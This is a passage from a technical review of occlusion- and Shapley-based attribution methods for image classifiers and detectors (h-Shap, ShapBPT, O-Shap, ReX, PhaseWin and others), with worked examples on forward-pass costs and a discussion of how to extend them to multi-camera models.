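The same thing happens when a model needs two objects that lie in different quadrants. Each of the two quadrants gets a value of 0.35 in the first game, but once h-Shap hides everything outside one of them, the score stays low no matter which parts of that quadrant are visible. h-Shap can therefore miss joint evidence that HiPe finds, although it can also detect redundant evidence that HiPe misses. An object that straddles the border between quadrants can cause a similar problem, so Teneggi and colleagues propose shifting the grid and averaging the maps.

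### Crosses, parasites and green lights

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three yes-or-no, single-image tasks that roughly fit the assumption. The first used artificial pictures of 100 by 120 pixels containing coloured shapes of 10 by 10 pixels. A small network trained to detect whether a picture contained at least one cross was over 99% accurate. Teneggi and colleagues computed attribution maps for 300 pictures with one cross and 300 with six.

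For the second task, they trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, to detect trophozoites (a growth stage of the malaria parasite) in 1,200 by 1,600 pixel images of blood smears. Its accuracy also exceeded 99%, and they explained all 112 positive test images that it classified correctly. For the third task, they trained another ResNet18 to detect green traffic lights in video frames from San Diego. It was about 95% accurate, and they explained 300 correct detections.

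They scored the maps by F1, which combines the share of the labelled object that a map covers with the share of the map that lies on the object. h-Shap was more accurate than the other Shapley-based methods in all three experiments and 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster, and its maps were less accurate. The number of crosses did not affect h-Shap's accuracy, whereas the other methods did worse when there was only one cross.

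F1 measures agreement with the labels. In the first experiment, this is close to a test of faithfulness, because the shapes appear independently and a network that is almost always right has little to use besides the crosses. In the traffic scenes, the network could also have learned from the lamp housing or the junction layout. When Teneggi and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels in the two real datasets, the output did not always fall steadily. They attribute this to the networks satisfying the assumption only approximately.

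### Owen values and the Partition Explainer

HiPe tests a region with everything else visible, while h-Shap tests it with everything outside its parent hidden. Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players arranged in groups, cover both of these contexts and many in between. Any subset of the other regions in a region's own group can be visible, but every other group is either completely visible or completely hidden.

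*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The ordinary Shapley value of player 1 averages its effect over 32 combinations of the other five players. The Owen value uses only eight combinations, because player 2 and the two other groups, each as a whole, can be present or absent. The reduction grows quickly when the groups contain smaller groups.

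The Partition Explainer applies this idea to a tree. It is part of SHAP, a software package for attribution with Shapley values. For images, it cuts the picture in half along its longer side, cuts each half in the same way, and so on. Let T be a region that splits into T₁ and T₂, let i be a pixel in T₁, and let Q be the part of the image outside T that is visible. The value of the pixel is

Ω(Q, T) = ½ Ω(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ω(Q, T₁)

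The method thus examines T₁ once with its sibling T₂ visible and once with it hidden, and averages the results. At a region that it does not split further, it divides the difference v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) equally among the pixels of T. The calculation starts with the whole image as T and with Q empty. Rashid and colleagues derived this recursive formula because they could not find it in the literature. A contributor to SHAP on GitHub says that the result for a tree with several levels should instead be called the Winter value.

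Each split takes two new forward passes, one with only T₁ added to Q and one with only T₂ added. It also creates four smaller problems, since each half has two contexts. A balanced tree of depth d therefore needs 2 + 8 + 32 + … = ⅔(4^d − 1) passes, which is O(4^d). SHAP's documentation describes this growth as quadratic in the number of features, which is equivalent because a tree of depth d has 2^d end regions. Reaching all 256 regions of 14 by 14 pixels in a 224 by 224 image takes eight levels and 43,690 passes.

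For a photograph, the user sets a budget instead of running the full tree, and the program uses it on the regions with the largest effects. Rashid and colleagues describe the rule as splitting the region whose pixels have the largest total value. Judging by an older copy of its source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, the program does something slightly different. It keeps a queue of regions, each in a particular context, and ranks each entry by the absolute change in the target score multiplied by the entry's weight, which halves at every level. The default budget is 500 passes. When it runs out, the program divides each unsplit region's credit among its pixels, so a small budget gives a coarse map, but the values still add up to the correct total.

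The context matters in the two-wheel example. Suppose the wheels lie in different halves of the image. If the right wheel is visible, uncovering the left half doesn't change the score, so the program puts that entry at the end of the queue. If the right wheel is hidden, uncovering the left half raises the score by 0.7, so the program splits the left half next. It finds both wheels this way, and the same procedure works when the model needs two objects together. The ranking ignores the sign of the change, so regions that lower the target score count too. If positive and negative evidence cancel out inside a region, the program postpones that region but can still reach it with a larger budget, whereas HiPe and h-Shap discard it.

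These extra contexts require many more passes. In the traffic light example, only one small area affects the score. If the light lies inside a single 14-pixel region, the Partition Explainer needs eight halvings to isolate it, and the number of contexts doubles each time. This takes 2 × (2⁸ − 1) = 510 passes, slightly more than the default budget. h-Shap needs four splits of 16 passes, or 64 in total, if its assumption holds. HiPe needed 119 passes.

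The result also depends on the tree. Suppose a photograph shows three sheep, any one of which is enough to raise the probability of "sheep" from 0.2 to 0.9. Their Shapley values are equal, at about 0.23 each. If the first cut leaves two sheep on the left and one on the right, the Owen values are 0.175 for each sheep on the left and 0.35 for the one on the right. The sheep on the right gets twice as much credit as each of the others only because of where the cut fell. According to SHAP's documentation, the tree makes no difference for linear models, in which the effects of the features add up.

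### A tree built from similar pixels

A straight cut through the middle of a photograph usually passes through objects. The Partition Explainer must then make many more cuts to trace their outlines, and each additional level takes more computation than the last. Rashid and colleagues' method, ShapBPT, therefore builds the tree from the image itself. It uses a binary partition tree, a structure originally developed for image and video coding.

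The construction starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance

dist(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) = clr² · area · √perimeter

All three quantities describe the region that would result from the merger. The term clr² is the squared difference between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel, summed over the channels, so uniform patches merge first. The area term delays the merging of large regions and keeps the tree reasonably balanced, while the perimeter term favours compact shapes. After n − 1 mergers, a single region covers the whole image. ShapBPT then works down this tree, using the same formula and type of budget as the Partition Explainer.

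Building the tree takes no forward passes because it uses only pixel colours. Rashid and colleagues assume that connected areas of similar colour will also have similar Shapley values. In their test on 100 photographs with a budget of 100 passes, removing the colour term reduced the best overlap with the labelled object by 24.4%, while removing the perimeter term reduced it by 3.8%. The assumption might not hold for a grey car on a grey road, since parts of the car could merge with the road before they merge with each other. ShapBPT can still separate the car from the road lower in the tree, but this takes more forward passes.

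Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the Partition Explainer, LIME and, where the model allowed it, gradient-based methods. They ran ShapBPT, the Partition Explainer and LIME with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 passes each. Two of the four accuracy scores are the insertion and deletion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues. The other two use intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the labelled object divided by the area they cover together. One is the highest value over all possible cut-offs of the map, and the other is the area under the curve of values across those cut-offs. In the results below, taken from the paper's text and technical appendix, "rectangular tree" means the Partition Explainer.

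| Test | Images | Model | Results for ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 574 from ImageNet | ResNet50 | At or near the top on all scores; rectangular tree slightly better on insertion |
| E2 | The same 574 | Artificial linear model | Better than the rectangular tree at each equal budget |
| E3 | 621 from ImageNet | Swin, a vision transformer | Best on all four scores |
| E4 | 274 from COCO | YOLO11s, an object detector | Better than the rectangular tree on most scores |
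| E5 | 400 faces | Convolutional network for hair colour and glasses | Strongest on overlap with the labelled area |
| E6 | 280 hazelnuts | Anomaly detector | Well ahead, especially on best overlap |
| E7 | 593 from ImageNet | ViT-Base16, a vision transformer | Clearly better than the rectangular tree |

The number of faces in E5 is uncertain because the appendix also gives 106 and 436. All seven tests use single images. E3 and E7 extend the evidence to vision transformers, which are hard to study by occlusion because they often still recognize a partly hidden object. Rashid and colleagues report that every method except ShapBPT gave confused maps for the Swin transformer, with much of the importance on the background.

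In E2, the artificial model's output is the fraction of the labelled object's pixels that are visible, so the correct attribution is known exactly. Every pixel of the object has the same value, and all other pixels have zero. Rashid and colleagues tested budgets from 100 to 2,000 passes in steps of 100, and the rectangular tree needed a much larger budget than ShapBPT to reach similar scores. This is good evidence that ShapBPT outlines objects in fewer passes. But the pixels' effects in this model are additive, so the test does not measure how well either tree handles redundant or joint evidence.

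The statistical tests in the appendix add little. For each score in E1 to E7, an analysis of variance rejects the hypothesis that all methods have the same mean, mostly with very small p-values. This result does not show that ShapBPT beats any particular competitor. The analysis also treats the scores as independent, although every method explained the same images.

ShapBPT's overlap scores can be high even when its maps don't show what the model uses, because the edges of its regions follow changes of colour, which often coincide with an object's outline. Suppose a classifier recognizes a brown dog on grass by its face alone. If the budget runs out before ShapBPT separates the face from the body, ShapBPT spreads the credit over the whole dog. The map then matches the labelled outline almost perfectly and gets a higher overlap score than a map showing only the face. Insertion and deletion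 scores are less prone to this error because they depend on the model's response, and the comparison in E1 was mixed on those scores.

### What people preferred

Rashid and colleagues also showed maps from E1 to 20 graduate students with a technical background in machine learning. For each of four photographs (a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench), each student ranked four unlabelled maps by how much they helped them understand the prediction. This produced 80 rankings.

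| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

An overall test found a significant difference between the methods (p = 0.0002). In pairwise comparisons, ShapBPT's lead was statistically significant only over the Partition Explainer (p = 0.00008). Against Grad-CAM and LIME, the p-values were 0.079 and 0.092, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary.

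The ranking is not evidence of faithfulness, because the students could not know which pixels the model used. They saw a photograph and four maps of it, but not how the prediction changed when the highlighted parts were hidden. If the model had recognized the butterfly by the flower underneath it, a map with a sharp outline of the butterfly could still have come first. In later discussions, the students said they liked ShapBPT's maps because they were clear and crisp, with little noise or blur. Those are qualities of the picture that result from how ShapBPT draws its regions. A study of usefulness could instead ask people to predict what the model will do when part of the image is hidden, and check their answers against the model's output.

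### Grouping regions by the model's response

ShapBPT groups pixels without using the model's outputs. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, February 2026) uses the image to form the smallest regions and the model's outputs to build the rest of the tree. O-Shap first applies Canny edge detection, which finds sharp changes in brightness, and treats each area enclosed by edges as a region. For each region G, it replaces all other pixels with a mean value and runs the model to get a score f(G). It merges neighbouring regions if the difference |f(Gᵢ) − f(Gⱼ)| is small, and continues, usually over four or five levels, until one region covers the image. It then computes Owen values on the resulting tree.

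Zhou and colleagues want the tree to have what they call the positive T-property, which means that if the model recognizes a category in a small region, it also recognizes it in the larger region that contains it. Otherwise a search from the top could discard a large region that contains important evidence. They show that rectangular cuts do not guarantee this property, because a dog's face may end up in a rectangle full of distracting background.

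The proof that O-Shap does guarantee this property assumes that the score of a merged region is the average of the scores of its parts, which is not generally true of neural networks. Two halves of a face may each score close to zero and together score 0.9. The merging rule also fails when the first regions are too small for the model to recognize anything, because they all have nearly the same score and the rule cannot distinguish parts of the object from parts of the background. h-Shap reached the same limit with its patches of 5 by 5 pixels.

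Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with six other methods on ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50. The table's first score, the energy-based pointing game, measures how much of a map's total importance falls on the labelled object. Times are for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Method | Energy-based pointing game | Mean overlap with object | Bounding-box score | F1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
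| O-Shap | 0.569 | 0.338 | 0.471 | 0.417 | 2.52 |
| SHAP | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.615 | 0.402 | 3.65 |
| h-Shap | 0.478 | 0.225 | 0.494 | 0.411 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.265 | 0.130 | 0.373 | 0.382 | 5.80 |

O-Shap's clearest advantage is its overlap with the object's outline. It does worse than both SHAP and h-Shap on the bounding-box score, and its F1 is only slightly higher than that of h-Shap, which takes a fifth of the time. The SHAP row must report an approximation, since nobody can compute exact Shapley values for 50,176 pixels in a few seconds, but Zhou and colleagues do not say which one. Their comparison does not include ShapBPT.

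O-Shap's running time barely depends on network size, rising from 2.36 seconds for ResNet18 to 2.55 for ResNet101, while the time for RISE more than triples. Forward passes therefore probably account for only a small part of O-Shap's time, and most of it may go into finding and merging the regions. That would be an advantage for a large multi-view model with slow forward passes, but Zhou and colleagues tested only single images.

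All the scores in the table measure agreement with human labels. Zhou and colleagues also list the area over the perturbation curve, which tests how altering the image changes the prediction, as a quality measure, but they report no values for it. It is therefore unclear whether grouping regions by the model's response makes the attribution more faithful or only improves the outline.

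## Searching for a minimal or ranked set of regions

HiPe and the Shapley methods give each region a score. A user may instead want to know which few regions are enough for the model to reach the same output, or how the regions rank in importance. One can easily check a set of regions by showing the model only those regions and seeing whether the output stays the same. Finding the smallest such set is much harder because, as with exact Shapley values, there are too many combinations to try, so practical methods approximate it.

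### Responsibility and redundancy

Responsibility measures how close a part is to being decisive. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) explains it with a vote among 11 people. If the result is 6–5, each member of the majority can overturn it alone and has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five others must switch sides before any one voter can overturn the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

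*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) applied this idea to images in a tool named CET. A region's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must be hidden before hiding this region changes the predicted class. Hiding those k regions alone must leave the class unchanged. If no set of other regions meets these conditions, the region's responsibility is zero.

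Suppose the car photograph is cut into quadrants, with one wheel in each of the two lower ones. Hiding any single quadrant leaves the class as "car", so single occlusions give all four quadrants a score of zero. But hiding either wheel changes the class if the other is already hidden. Each wheel's quadrant therefore has k = 1 and a responsibility of 1/2, while the two upper quadrants have a responsibility of zero.

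Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, published in a journal in June 2026, present a successor named ReX with a different definition. Call a set of regions sufficient if the model still gives the original class when everything else is hidden, and minimal if no region can be left out. In ReX, a region's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it. This nearly reverses the meaning of the numbers:

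| Evidence, each piece in its own quadrant | Responsibility in CET | Responsibility in ReX |
|---|---|---|
| Two wheels, either is enough | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Two objects, both needed | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Three sheep, any one is enough | 1/3 each | 1 each |

Both definitions separate the first two cases, which Shapley values cannot do. They also give zero to the same regions if hiding more of the image never restores the class. In the ReX paper, the worked example follows the new definition but the printed algorithm calculates the old one, so interpreting the numbers requires checking which version the software uses.

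CET and ReX test only whether the top class changes, so they work on a model that returns only a label. But they ignore a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.4 if the class stays on top. To apply them to a detection's confidence or a robot's command, the user would first have to decide how large a change counts.

### From responsibility to a sufficient set

ReX searches as follows.

1. Cut the image into four rectangles at a random point and run the model on every combination of visible rectangles. This takes 14 passes, since the results for the full image and the fully hidden one need no new test.
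2. Calculate the responsibility of each rectangle and find the combinations that still give the original class. By default, continue with only the smallest of these.
3. Cut each rectangle in that combination into four and repeat. If the combination has two rectangles, keep one visible while dividing the other, then swap them.
4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four rectangles have the same responsibility.
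5. Start again with a new random cut, 20 times by default. Spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels and average the results.
6. Hide the whole image and uncover pixels in order of responsibility until the model gives the original class again. The visible pixels are the explanation.

Step 3 keeps evidence that affects the output only in combination, whereas h-Shap can lose it. When an object lies across the centre of the image, all four quadrants may be equally responsible, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. The random cuts help here because another cut is likely to produce regions that differ in responsibility.

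The default in step 2 can lose some of the redundancy that responsibility was meant to detect. If either wheel is enough on its own, each run follows only one of them, and the other appears in the map only if the random cuts in other runs lead to it. In an example from Chockler and colleagues, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. The map has a peak on either side of the person, but after 100 runs the peak around the rear tyre is much stronger than the other.

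ReX also relies on the assumption, common to all coarse-to-fine search, that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail in principle but say they have not seen it fail in practice.

If one rectangle is enough at every level and the cuts are about even, an image of 224 by 224 pixels needs seven levels to reach rectangles of fewer than 10 pixels. That takes 98 passes per run and about 2,000 for 20 runs, several times HiPe's estimated 300. Step 6 adds more passes because the printed algorithm runs the model after each pixel. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, the average explanation covered 3.3% of the image, or about 1,670 pixels.

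Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on four sets of single photographs. They measured the size of an explanation by applying step 6 to every method's map. They divided the insertion curve by the model's confidence in the full image, so the insertion score can exceed 1. The table gives their ImageNet results for ResNet50 and for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

| Method | Size, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Size, ViT | Insertion, ViT |
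|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 16.9% | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 62.8% | 0.29 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 22.5% | 0.73 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 33.6% | 0.60 |

ReX found the smallest explanations on all four datasets with both models, and also with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. This comparison favours ReX somewhat, because it takes sufficiency into account when ranking pixels and the other methods do not. Chockler and colleagues also claim that ReX is better on insertion, but LIME scores better than ReX on all four datasets with the vision transformer. ReX took about 4 seconds to produce a map and 6 to produce an explanation, while RISE took about 10 seconds for the map alone.

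The method was originally developed to handle evidence in several separate places. Chockler and colleagues placed artificial patches over parts of ImageNet photographs and checked whether the explanations included any of the patch. More than 60% of CET's explanations included none of it, almost 20% more than for RISE, the next best method. On unoccluded photographs with an inserted red panda, CET found the panda in 72.3% of cases, compared with 76.7% for DeepCover, an older tool.

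### Testing every region of a segmentation tree

CET and ReX cut the image at random and split only the promising parts. xAiTrees, the framework in *Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024), builds a complete tree of regions first, then tests every region down to a minimum size. Like ShapBPT, it builds the tree by merging neighbouring pixels into larger and larger regions. The merging can follow either the edges in the image or a pixel-level attribution computed from gradients, and computing the gradients requires access to the model's internals.

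xAiTrees hides each region in turn to give every node of the tree an occlusion score. With a minimum region size of 200 pixels, a 224 by 224 image has at most about 250 smallest regions, so a binary tree over them has at most about 500 nodes and takes about 500 passes. xAiTrees scores every small region regardless of earlier results, so it avoids HiPe's pruning errors. But it hides only one region at a time, so like HiPe it can miss redundant evidence.

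A region and its parent often have similar scores, so xAiTrees ranks regions by persistence, which measures how far a peak in the scores stands out from its surroundings in the tree. Suppose that hiding a dog's face lowers the target score by 0.5 and hiding its collar lowers it by 0.3. If the weakest region on the path between them in the tree has a score of 0.2, the collar's persistence is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. xAiTrees adds up the persistence values from the top of the tree to the bottom, so that small regions inherit importance from the larger ones around them. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog and its owner, where the eyes of both might have high persistence, but only the dog's eyes lie inside a face that matters for the class "dog".

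Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tested the method on cat and dog photographs with VGG16. Hiding the regions chosen by their best configuration changed the predicted class in 63% of images, compared with 5% to 7% for sliding-window occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME. Showing only the chosen regions changed the class in 4% of images, compared with 16% for LIME. On the small CIFAR-10 images with ResNet18, Grad-CAM did better when the chosen regions were hidden (47% against 41%), and LIME did slightly better when only the chosen regions were shown. These percentages depend on how much of the image each method selects, and Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues chose the best configuration after comparing several.

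### Greedy selection

A greedy search ranks all the regions by starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the region that most improves an objective, until none are left. *Less is More* (2024) builds its regions by cutting the image into a grid of patches, ordering them by importance in an existing saliency map, and grouping patches of similar rank. With 100 patches and 25 regions, the four highest-ranked patches form the first region, wherever they lie in the image. The search cannot separate them later, so errors in the saliency map can carry over into the final ranking. *Less is More* (2025), a follow-up, recommends patches of similar colour, a regular grid, or outlines from the segmentation model Segment Anything.

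Let U be the set of all regions and G(S) the target score when only the regions in S are visible. According to Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, both methods use the objective

F(S) = G(S) + G(U) − G(U∖S)

where U∖S means all regions except those in S. The first term is high if S is enough by itself. The rest is the drop in the score when S is hidden. If there are only two regions, the first step gives each of them exactly twice its Shapley value, so greedy search detects both redundant wheels and objects that the model needs together.

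The first step tests n regions, the next tests n − 1, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 evaluations of F. Each evaluation takes two passes, one with only S visible and one with S hidden, so a full ranking takes n(n + 1) passes, or 2,550 for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100. Six images with 50 regions each would need 90,300 passes.

Greedy selection of k regions achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in F over the empty set if adding a region never lowers F and if F is submodular, meaning that a region never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. At any step, adding all k regions of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best value, so under submodularity at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap by itself. Greedy selection picks a region that does at least as well, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap is left,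 which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

Gu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier methods, prove that F meets the condition for this guarantee only if the regions do not interact at all. The formula implies that a region adds exactly as much when it is chosen first as when it is chosen last. The condition requires that a region's contribution never grow as more regions are chosen, so the contribution must stay constant.

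Greedy search can misrank the three sheep, even though they have equal responsibility. The first sheep adds 0.7 to F because it is enough by itself to raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.9. The second adds nothing, because one sheep is already in the chosen set and another remains outside it. The third adds 0.7 because hiding the set now removes every sheep. After the first step, adding either remaining sheep does not increase F, so greedy search will rank any patch of grass with a tiny positive effect above both.

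### PhaseWin

Greedy search uses most of its passes to retest regions that had little effect the first time. PhaseWin (Gu et al., June 2026) avoids many of these tests by working in phases.

1. Test all remaining regions once and add the best one to the ranking.
2. Compare the other regions with it. Put those with a large enough share of its gain into a pool, leave weaker ones for the next phase, and discard the very weakest.
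3. Sort the pool by the gains already measured and retest only the leading candidates within a window of 16 or 32 regions. Add a candidate to the ranking or postpone it, depending on its new gain.
4. Start a new phase when a retested gain falls too far below the reference value from this phase.

Gu and colleagues tested PhaseWin on single images in four tasks, with models dating from 2016 to 2025. For classification, they used ImageNet photographs with ResNet-101 and two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They used Grounding DINO and Florence-2 for detection and locating a described object, and Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, for captions. The table shows some results for captions and for correct classifications and detections.

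| Task and model | Regions | Passes, greedy | Passes, PhaseWin | Insertion, greedy | Insertion, PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50 | 1,736 | 872 | 0.824 | 0.799 |
| Classification, CLIP RN101 | 50 | 1,737 | 951 | 0.653 | 0.598 |
| Detection, Grounding DINO | 50 | 2,549 | 537 | 0.520 | 0.479 |
| Detection, Grounding DINO | 100 | 10,100 | 2,853 | 0.546 | 0.514 |
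| Detection, Florence-2 | 50 | 2,548 | 2,184 | 0.768 | 0.762 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 | 2,932 | 1,402 | 0.628 | 0.616 |

The greedy counts for detection match the formula n(n + 1). The classification counts are lower, probably because the segmentation program produced only about 41 regions per image instead of 50.

Over all nine classification tests, PhaseWin kept 92.5% of greedy search's insertion score with 1.8 times fewer passes. The gap in score was largest when the model had misclassified the image and the target was the correct class. In that setting on CLIP RN101, PhaseWin scored 0.219 and greedy search 0.275, a drop of about a fifth. Gu and colleagues report up to 29 times fewer passes for Grounding DINO, but this figure compares PhaseWin on 50 regions with greedy search on 100. With 100 regions for both, PhaseWin used 6.7 times fewer passes in the same test.

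On Florence-2, PhaseWin reduced the number of passes for detection by only 14%. In an example that Gu and colleagues plot for this model, the score rises slowly at first and then faster as regions are added, which suggests that the regions raise the score mainly in combination. If so, a region's first measured gain poorly predicts its later value, and PhaseWin can safely skip little.

Gu and colleagues also give a proof that the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of regions. The proof assumes that the regions form groups, and that the first region chosen from a group always adds more to F than any later region from a group already represented. This conflicts with their own result about F. In a group of two or more, the assumption means that a region would add more if chosen first than if chosen last, but F makes the two contributions equal. The assumption can therefore hold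 only if every region is its own group. Then the proof allows the number of passes to grow with the square of the number of regions, as in greedy search.

The saving is thus an experimental result. With a window of 16 on Grounding DINO, the number of passes rose roughly in proportion to the number of regions, from 537 for 50 regions to 1,193 for 100. In the main comparison, however, Gu and colleagues used a window of 32 for 100 regions, which took 2,853 passes.

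The average loss also hides large differences between images. In 13.1% of the 27,000 classification cases, greedy search scored more than 10 points higher on insertion (on a 100-point scale), and these cases made up more than half of its total advantage. Gu and colleagues attribute these cases to segmentation that is too fine, and show that larger regions closed most of the gap in the three worst ones. However, a user cannot recognize such a case without also running the greedy search.

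### When the objective is also the test

Greedy search and PhaseWin do so well on insertion and deletion partly because they optimize almost exactly those scores. If all regions have the same area, the average of F over the steps of a ranking equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, plus the constant G(U). At each step, greedy search picks the region that raises this difference the most. Its insertion score of 0.824 on CLIP ViT-L/14, against 0.636 for RISE, shows that it optimizes its objective well, but is not independent evidence that its ranking is more faithful.

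Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, which measures how well the total attributed importance of random groups of regions matches the drop in the target score when those groups are hidden. On the same images, greedy search scored 0.174 and PhaseWin 0.172, slightly below a plain gradient map's 0.188, although the gradient map's insertion score was only 0.440. μ-fidelity may disadvantage methods that only rank regions, because it depends on the size of each region's score as well as the order.

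## Searching across several views of one scene

A robot may watch a cup with one camera on a stand and another on its wrist. If its model can find the cup in either image, hiding the cup in one barely changes the output, so a search that hides one region at a time may discard the regions containing the cup in both images. The same thing happens within a single photograph when either wheel is enough to identify a car. The risk is greater with several views because people often add a camera as a backup for another.

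Extending a coarse-to-fine search to several images means deciding how the images enter the tree, whether they share a threshold, and whether to hide a region in one view or in every view that shows the same part of the scene. A search of preprints up to November 2026 found no test of a coarse-to-fine region search on a multi-view model, although one may exist elsewhere. The pass counts and worked examples below therefore come from reasoning about the single-image algorithms. The experiments described after them were run on real multi-view models, but none searched from coarse to fine. They hid whole cameras, whole objects or random patches, or compared attention maps.

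### One cup, two cameras

Suppose the target score is a detector's confidence that there is a cup on the table. The score is 0.90 when cameras A and B both show the cup, 0.88 when only A's cup region is visible, 0.86 when only B's is visible, and 0.10 when neither is.

| Measurement | Cup region in A | Cup region in B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when only this region is hidden | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Rise when only this region is visible | 0.78 | 0.76 |
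| Shapley value | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Hiding both regions together lowers the score by 0.80. The drops from hiding each region alone add up to only 0.06, while the Shapley values add up to 0.80.

Suppose camera A also shows a bright label on the table, and hiding the label lowers the score by 0.10. HiPe's mid-range threshold is then 0.05, so the search stops refining both cup regions and uses its remaining passes on the label. The map shows the label in detail and the cup as two faint blurs, although the cup accounts for eight times as much of the score.

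Random masking would still find the cup, but each additional camera that shows the cup halves the share of masks that hide it completely, from one in four with two cameras to one in 16 with four.

### How the images enter the tree

The easiest way to reuse a single-image program is to tile all the images into one large picture, search that picture, and cut it apart before each forward pass. Six images of 224 by 224 pixels, in two rows of three, make a picture of 672 by 448 pixels. Applying HiPe's rule to this picture gives a grid of 9 by 9 cells and 64 windows of about 149 by 100 pixels at the first level. Six separate grids would have 294 first-level windows in total, each 56 by 56 pixels.

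Tiling saves passes at the start because each window covers nearly five times the area, but larger windows are also more likely to contain positive and negative evidence that cancels out. Of the 64 windows, 28 straddle a border between images. Such a window might hide parts of both the front and rear views, and the resulting drop can't be attributed to either view until the next level separates them. Hiding both is an advantage if the two images show the same object at that border, but this depends on how the user arranged the tiles.

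If each image has its own grid, no window crosses a border, and the search can still compare scores across images. However, HiPe's underweighting of image edges then matters more. Neighbouring cameras on a car overlap at the edges of their images, so an object in both views lies at the right edge of one image and the left edge of the other. HiPe halves the object's score in both images, and redundancy lowers it further. Averaging the overlapping windows would correct the halving but not the loss from redundancy.

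A third design makes whole cameras the first level of the tree. The search hides each image in turn, which takes six passes, and subdivides only those that affected the score. This avoids many passes when one camera holds all the evidence. But the cup problem can now affect whole images. The cup stays visible in camera B when A is hidden, and in A when B is hidden, so the search may discard two complete images instead of two regions.

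### One threshold or one for each view

The traffic light in the earlier example is visible in only one of six cameras and is the only thing that affects the score. HiPe needs 119 passes to find it when searching that camera's image alone. The table shows how many passes it takes to search all six images, excluding the single pass on the unmodified images.

| Design | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Separate grids, one threshold per image | 119 + 5 × 1,235 = 6,294 |
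| Separate grids, one threshold for all images | 294 + 33 + 37 = 364 |
| Whole cameras first, then HiPe in the camera that mattered | 6 + 119 = 125 |

The first row is so high because the threshold in an image without evidence is zero, so HiPe searches the five irrelevant images in full. In a real network, the search would follow small random drops instead. If HiPe kept a fifth of the windows, the total would be 119 + 5 × 286 = 1,549.

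Separate thresholds do protect weak views from strong ones. If a third camera had shown the label, the thresholds for A and B would have been 0.02 and 0.01, and both cup regions would have passed. With the label in A, only the cup region in B passes. Even when both pass, their scores in the map are still 0.04 and 0.02, because the threshold determines only where the search continues, not how it measures an effect.

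Separate thresholds can also mislead a reader comparing views. Lopez and colleagues show activation maps for one breast exam and conclude that their network learns from both X-rays, unlike its conventional counterpart, because its maps highlight areas in both. Such a comparison needs a common scale. If a program searches each X-ray with its own threshold and scales each map to its own maximum, a view with almost no influence looks as detailed and as bright as the other.

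A sensible compromise would be to give each view its own threshold but search it further only if its highest score exceeds a small fraction, perhaps 5%, of the highest score in any view. This would skip the five empty cameras in the traffic light example after the first level but keep a weak view that still has some measurable effect. The user would also have to choose the fraction, and nobody has tested what value works.

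The search could also divide a fixed number of regions instead of using a threshold. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) does something close to this on single images as large as whole microscope slides. It uses one pass for the original image, 16 for the first partition and four for each region it divides, so dividing up to k regions at each of ℓ levels takes at most 17 + 4kℓ passes. When the search nears its limit, it divides the regions with the largest absolute change first.

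With six camera images, each cut into 16 squares of 56 pixels, the same scheme would take 1 + 96 passes for the first level. Two more levels would reach squares of 14 pixels and, with k = 3, add 24 passes, for a total of 121. The three regions would include the label and the cup in both images, provided that nothing else had a larger effect. With k = 1, the search would follow only the label, and a user cannot know beforehand that three is enough.

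*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* also describes a safeguard for evidence outside the searched regions. The method applies 127 random masks over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, then uses regression to estimate each cell's effect. If such masks hid each cup region half the time, independently of the other, the estimate for the region in A would be close to ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.78 = 0.41, the same as its Shapley value. However, the method ranks the small regions with positive scores from the tree search ahead of everything else, so a cup that only the regression detected would still come after the label.

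### Hiding the same part of the scene in every view

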